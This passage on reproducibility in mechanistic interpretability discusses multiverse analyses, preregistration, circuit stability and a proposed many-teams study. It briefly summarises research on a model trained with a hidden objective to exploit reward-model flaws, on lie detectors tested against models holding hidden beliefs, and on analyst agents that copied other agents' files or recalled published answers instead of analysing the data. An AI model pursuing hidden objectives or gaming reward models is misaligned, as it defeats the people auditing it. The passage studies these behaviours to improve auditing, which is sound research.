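A team can check untested settings with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of options. Three replacement values, two metrics, two ways of averaging and three circuit sizes give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 specifications. If that is too many to run, the team can start from its main analysis and change one setting at a time, which takes only seven runs. The shorter version misses settings that matter only in combination, as the architecture and sparsity of an autoencoder did. A multiverse also leaves fewer analyses to hide if the team publishes the whole grid, but the team can still leave inconvenient options out of the grid. Mahale's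 acceptance rule for filed claims has the same weakness.

An experiment by Méloux and colleagues shows why reporting the value of a setting isn't enough. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and searched for circuits in GPT-2 small at each one. The overlap between circuits was most variable, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. If a researcher had used only 0.2 and reported it, readers still would not know that the circuit came from the least stable part of the range. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of strengths instead of at a single one. They add that weak and strong noise test for different things, so a circuit that changes between them is not necessarily wrong at either strength.

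### Preregistering exploratory work

Preregistration deals with unreported alternatives because anyone can compare the plan with the paper. The plan can include several analyses, and Mahale preregistered a grid of them.

One objection to planning an analysis in detail beforehand is that interpretability researchers often don't know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, and then for heads that affect those heads. They could not have planned the second search in detail before seeing the result of the first.

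This is a good argument against preregistering the search, but the team can separately test the claims that the search produces. For example, Wang and colleagues claim that their three name movers copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name, and counted how often that name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of samples for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A team could choose new names and sentences, register the prediction that the figure will stay above 90%, and run the test once. The team would still be free to search as before, and would report the search as exploratory.

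Biderman and colleagues say a good test of an explanation is whether it predicts the model's behaviour on examples unlike those that suggested it. The examples should be chosen so that the proposed mechanism still applies but the likely shortcuts fail. For a truth probe, negated statements meet these conditions.

Biderman and colleagues also give an example of a prediction made in advance: researchers expected language models to memorise text better if they saw it late in training. The first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues see this as science working as it should, though it would look much the same if researchers had kept changing the method until they got the answer they expected. The example is reassuring because the first, negative result is public, so readers can weigh it against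 the later ones.

A harder problem for preregistration is that the model usually exists already. Nichols and colleagues describe preregistration as publishing the hypotheses and plans before anyone collects data, and a brain researcher can prove that the scans came later. But a team studying a public language model could run the test in private, see that it works and then register it, and the time stamp would look the same as if it had registered first. The team could make this more difficult by having someone else write the test prompts after registration, or by making its prediction about a model that hasn't been released.

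Testing on a held-out set limits the harm from unreported alternatives, just as it corrects for picking the best layer, but readers still don't learn what the alternatives were. They also have to trust that the team used the held-out set only once.

Nichols and colleagues mention another safeguard, blinded analysis, in which researchers fix the whole analysis while the labels are hidden or scrambled. Someone training a truth probe could choose which statements to exclude and which metric to use without knowing which choices favour the probe. Blinding can't help them choose the best layer, because that requires the real labels.

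### How stable a circuit should be

A team can test how its sample of prompts affects the result without inventing any alternatives, by resampling the prompts it already has. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and reporting the average Jaccard index over all pairs of the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8, and otherwise warning readers that its structure may be unreliable. They don't derive the 0.8 threshold, and they want the field to discuss it.

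Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. Two circuits of 20 edges would pass if they shared 18 (18/22 = 0.82) but not if they shared 17 (17/23 = 0.74).

Most of the published figures are far below this. The average was 0.561, and of the eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passed. GPT-2 small scored 0.67 on the indirect-object task, the same score as two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. Many readers would probably call that fairly good agreement, so failing scores can reflect quite different degrees of instability. All eight figures come from one paper and one scoring method.

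A circuit's result depends on how the team resamples. On newly generated datasets, three of the eight combinations scored above 0.8 and a fourth scored 0.80. The guideline refers to the bootstrap, and a team that reported only the more flattering test would be making the kind of omission the guideline is meant to discourage. The same method will also usually look more stable on a larger dataset, because averages over more prompts vary less.

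Similar averages can also come from very different patterns of overlap. Under the bootstrap, the standard Llama model averaged 0.42 on greater-than and 0.39 on the indirect-object task, but the standard deviations across pairs of circuits were about 0.08 and 0.33. Nearly all pairs overlapped to a similar, moderate degree on greater-than. On the indirect-object task, some pairs must have been almost identical and others almost entirely different, which could mean that the search was switching between a few distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the variance as well.

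The bootstrap varies only the sample of prompts. A circuit could pass and still change completely with another replacement value, so the index is not a substitute for a multiverse analysis. It also doesn't show that the circuit explains the model's behavior. On new datasets, Llama's circuits for subject-verb agreement had an average overlap of 0.80, at the guideline, but their answers differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

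## Whether several teams should analyse the same model

No published study seems to have given several independent teams the same network and the same precise questions about its inner workings and compared their answers, as NARPS did for brain imaging. A few projects have done part of this.

### Projects that come close

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not find the objective.

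With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Because the teams had unequal access, the fourth team's failure is also weak evidence of how often equally equipped teams would disagree. The teams had to identify the model's objective but not the components that carried it out, so two teams could both succeed and still describe the inside of the model differently. But unlike in NARPS, the organisers knew the right answer.

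In a second project, several laboratories worked with one method, the attribution graph. This is a diagram of how features influence each other, and finally the output, while a model answers a single prompt. The features usually come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and learn to imitate a model's MLPs. Anthropic first used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In August 2025, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) reported on attempts to repeat that work. By then, three groups had written their own versions of the method.

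According to the report, the replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the small model Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", although other paths led straight from Dallas to Austin. Because the replications used smaller, openly available models, they show that the method finds similar things in different models, but not whether two teams would find the same thing in one model. The report describes selected examples and doesn't count how many attempts failed.

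Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* returned to a model and task that others had already studied. The researchers used transcoders to examine how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. They found useful features without much searching, but the mechanism looked somewhat different from the one in the original study. Some features responded only to years ending in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the way transcoders are trained. They describe a similar mismatch for addition. Earlier researchers found that models arrange numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs show something like a lookup table.

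In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of small networks trained on group operations, such as working out which single shuffle of a deck equals two shuffles in a row. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the networks multiply matrices that stand for the shuffles. A year later, Stander and colleagues explained the networks with cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related shuffles. A third paper reconciled the two in 2025. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly.

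The reconciliation came two years after the first paper. If the two teams had answered the same question about the same networks, they would probably have noticed the conflict much sooner.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. The advice that holds up best would become guidelines for auditors, and software would track which results each claim depends on. In one of their examples, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a result that appeared in a comment on a blog post.

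Nobody has tested the platform, and Lan and colleagues concede that it needs active users, which it doesn't have yet. It also couldn't replace a many-analysts study. Reviewers would choose claims they found important or doubtful, so the share that failed would not show how often findings in general depend on the analyst. Reviewers would also know the published answer before they started.

### AI agents as the analysts

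AI agents have made many-analysts studies far cheaper, at least for ordinary data analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, including the red-card data. They specified the quantity to estimate and left the other choices to the agents. An AI auditor checked all 4,946 runs, and 67% passed. On a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed gave estimates ranging from negative to positive.

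Bertran and colleagues also tested the effect of changing an analyst's instructions, which is hard to do with people. Agents openly encouraged to search for support for the hypothesis supported it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, without encouraging a search, made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that had searched for support, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

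In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents six questions about ten years of trading in a stock-market fund. The experiment cost $1,558, while the human study it imitated had taken 343 researchers about 27 person-years. The agents also disagreed, but their analyses varied less than their number suggests. All 50 agents built on one model chose the same kind of measure for market efficiency, and 87% of the 100 built on another model chose a different one. On a choice like this, using fifty copies of a model adds little to using one. All 150 agents fitted a trend by ordinary regression, and none tried the approach that 58% of the human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

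The agents also copied each other. In trial runs where they were not isolated from each other, some found and used other agents' files. Gao and Xiao later showed all the agents the five best-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% then switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had worked out which measure was better, they would not have switched in both directions.

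Agents in interpretability have so far worked more like a single team. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proposes hypotheses about a model, tests them with a library of 32 methods, and checks whether supported conclusions still hold when the method, dataset or model changes. They tested its reliability by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. But in its case studies, the agents for every stage of the research ran on the same language model.

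Another problem is that agents used as independent analysts of a well-known circuit might rely on what they remember about it. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. The indirect-object circuit is famous enough that agents could probably describe it without examining GPT-2.

### What several teams would add

Independent analysts can make choices that are missing from a grid like the one in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into fixed categories, but about a third of the 1,120 decisions did not fit, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026). At least one of these changed a conclusion.

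Teams also make mistakes that a grid leaves out, such as the misspecified models in NARPS. Such mistakes can affect the results of a single interpretability paper, as can defensible choices, so a study that includes both gives a better idea of how far to trust one paper.

Having several teams analyse the same model would also show which settings are popular, whereas a grid counts rare and common ones equally. Surveying researchers about their habits would be cheaper, but people don't always remember or report every setting they use.

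Finally, having several teams analyse the same model could test how well researchers judge the reliability of their own field. NARPS participants greatly overestimated how many teams would report an effect for each hypothesis, but ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly by that number. If interpretability researchers predicted similarly, their forecasts could help decide which published circuits to recheck first, even though the predicted percentages would be too high.

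### Cost and cheaper alternatives

Interpretability is a small field, and researchers who repeat an analysis have less time for new ones. The finance study took 27 person-years, or about two months for each of its 164 teams. At that rate, 20 teams would need more than three person-years.

That time could go to studying more models. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it too. Chughtai and colleagues saw all the mechanisms for group operations only after studying many more networks, and they recommend such checks to others. When a field has few researchers, they probably learn more from studying a second model than from analysing the first a twentieth time.

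This is a good reason not to make many-analysts studies routine, but a weaker reason not to run a single study to find out how large the problem is. Once a team has written its code, running it on a second model takes little extra work, so one study could cover two models. Recruiting teams also looks feasible, since the lie-detector competition in July 2026 attracted 19.

Another alternative is for one team to rerun its own analysis under many settings, and agents can now do much of this work. In the second part of their study, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options for analyzing a published paper's data, another reject the invalid ones, and a third run the analysis with combinations of the rest. The median cost was $56 per paper. A rerun of this kind is a good first step in checking whether a particular circuit still appears under other settings.

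But a grid can also contain errors. Across Gao and Xiao's ten papers, reviewing agents found five mistakes serious enough to make results untrustworthy, including an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test. The agents worked from the same list of options, so they could catch faulty code more easily than a missing option. Teams are therefore most useful after a grid has shown that a finding depends on analysts' choices, because they can show which of those choices people actually make and which options the grid left out.

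### Vague questions and shared tools

Teams can disagree because they read a question differently. In Gao and Xiao's study, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers about volume, and both answers could be right. The question "Which heads identify the indirect object?" is just as open to interpretation, because zero ablation and mean ablation test different parts of the task.

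The organisers can avoid much of this by stating the quantity exactly, as Bertran and colleagues did, and letting the teams decide how to estimate it. But published claims are often vague, so a study of precise claims may understate how differently people would test published ones. The organisers could include a few vague claims from real papers but should report those answers separately.

Agreement between teams can also be misleading. Anthropic released a free library for making attribution graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and within months people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. If 20 teams used the same library and the same ready-made transcoders, a flaw in either could lead all of them to the same wrong answer.

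Using different tools offers some protection against assumptions built into any one of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies with ordinary neurons in place of transcoder features and reports analogous results. The organisers could reserve places for teams with unusual tools and check whether their answers differ from the other teams'. This wouldn't expose an assumption that every tool shares, because the organisers need to know the right answer to detect one.

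### Testing a claim by intervention

Collecting the opinions of 20 teams may seem unnecessary because researchers can intervene on a model directly. If removing an attention head destroys a behaviour, that result does not depend on how many teams expected it.

But the analyst has to choose the intervention, and Miller and colleagues showed that such choices could move a single circuit's score from below zero to above 100%. Barez and colleagues warn of the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name alone. Two teams could both carry out their experiments correctly and still disagree, because a team that removes the heads one at a time sees no change and concludes that neither matters, while a team that removes both sees the behaviour disappear and concludes that they are essential.

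Every team should use interventions, since a direct test is usually better evidence than agreement among most teams. The conclusion still depends on the analyst, because two teams may remove different parts of the model.

### Models with a known answer

Nobody knew whether the amygdala responded to losses in the NARPS experiment, so the organisers could measure the teams' agreement but not their accuracy. Interpretability researchers can build a known mechanism into a network and check which teams find it.

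Agreement alone is a poor guide to accuracy. If each team is right with probability a, independently of the others, then

pairwise disagreement rate = 2a(1 − a)

Teams that are right 90% of the time contradict each other in 18% of pairs, and so do teams that are wrong 90% of the time. In NARPS, 66 of 70 teams answered no to each of the amygdala hypotheses. Those teams may have been right, or they may have missed a real effect.

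Researchers can plant a mechanism in several ways. They can compile a program into a transformer, like the one Miller and colleagues used, so that they know every step of its algorithm. They can also train a network to use a circuit of their choice, as Gupta and colleagues did for the *InterpBench* benchmark. In a larger language model, they can fine-tune a hidden objective, as in the auditing game. For sparse autoencoders, they can generate artificial activations from known features. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a benchmark with 16,000 such features.

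A team could do well on a compiled network with a method that fails on a language model. A compiled network does one job, often by a single route, while a language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks and may have backup routes for each.

When organisers plant a behaviour more realistically, they know less about how the model produces it. In the auditing game, they knew which objective the training had instilled but not which attention heads and MLPs implemented it. Planted behaviour may also differ from behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Cooney's lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models told to lie, so a detector's score can depend heavily on how the experimenters produced the falsehood.

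Even with a compiled network, the organisers' diagram may not be the only correct description. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced one tiny network's answers perfectly. It would be fairer to score teams on whether their predictions hold than on whether they draw the same diagram. For example, a team might predict that removing a certain part stops the behaviour.

If teams know that something is hidden, they also keep searching until they find it, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The organisers should therefore include models with nothing planted, so that false alarms count against a team.

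### A possible study

Gemma-2-2B would be a suitable model because it is small enough for a university laboratory and researchers have already published transcoders and sparse autoencoders for it. The organisers could ask every team to assess the same twelve claims, six about the ordinary model and six about altered copies.

A claim about the ordinary model might be: "On prompts of the form 'The state containing [city] has its capital in', replacing the model's representation of the state in layers 8 to 16 with that of another state changes the answer to the other state's capital at least half the time." This specifies the behaviour, the kind of prompt, the layers and the size of the effect. The teams would choose the cities and how to find and replace the representation.

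The organisers could plant a mechanism in a known place by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some new behaviour while letting only three layers change. Restoring the old weights in those layers would remove the behaviour, which would confirm the location. Gemma's original weights are public, so a team could find the altered layers by subtracting them from the copy's weights. The organisers would prevent this by first training the whole model a little longer on ordinary text and keeping that version private. The teams would judge claims such as "The planted change lies in layers 10 to 12". Three of the six claims about altered copies would be false, and one of those would concern a copy with nothing planted.

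All teams would have the same access and about two months, and would agree not to discuss their results. For each claim, a team would submit:

- yes, no or "cannot tell", with a probability that the claim is true;
- an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty;
- the raw scores of all the components it examined, including those below its threshold;
- its code and a log of the analyses it tried and abandoned;
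- a forecast of the share of teams that will answer yes.

The submissions would stay sealed until the deadline, because even an honest team might recheck its work after seeing that others disagreed. The organisers could use the raw scores to apply one threshold to every team's results, as in NARPS. The effect estimates would show whether teams disagreed about the size of an effect or only about how certain they were, which the NARPS maps usually could not show.

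The organisers would use the stated probabilities to test each team's confidence on the planted claims. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A team that gives a claim 90% scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so an overconfident team can do worse than one that answers 50% every time. Researchers outside the study could also forecast the results before the organisers open the submissions.

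Afterwards, the organisers could build a grid from the settings the teams had used and work out which settings caused the disagreement. Teams could also read each other's code and revise their answers, but the sealed answers should remain the main result. Gao and Xiao's agents easily converged by copying, and people may do the same.

AI agents built on several companies' models could take part as a separate group, each isolated from the others. The organisers should not add the agents' answers to the human teams' total, since hundreds of nearly identical answers would far outnumber the human ones. If the agents made the same choices and mistakes as the human teams, later studies could rely on them much more.

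### How many teams

If a share p of all researchers would answer yes to a claim, the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of n teams is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table shows this margin when the true share is 30%, and the chance that at least one team makes a choice that 5% of researchers would make.

| Teams | Margin for a 30% share | Chance of seeing the 5% choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 64% |
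| 40 | ±14 points | 87% |
| 70 | ±11 points | 97% |
| 150 | ±7 points | over 99% |

With 20 teams, an observed share of 30% is compatible with a true share from about 10% to 50%. The pairwise disagreement rate could then be between 18% and 50%, so the study couldn't show whether researchers mostly agree about that claim or are evenly split. Even with 70 teams, the range for the true share would be 19% to 41%. The formula also assumes that the teams are a random sample of researchers, which recruiting more volunteers doesn't ensure.

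A small study can estimate average accuracy more precisely than the split on any one claim. Twenty teams judging six planted claims give 120 answers. If 70% are correct and all the answers are independent, the margin is about ±8 points. Answers from the same team are probably related, because a team that makes a mistake on one claim may repeat it on the next. With a correlation of 0.2 between a team's answers, the margin grows to about ±12 points, which is narrow enough to distinguish 70% accuracy from guessing, but not from 80%.
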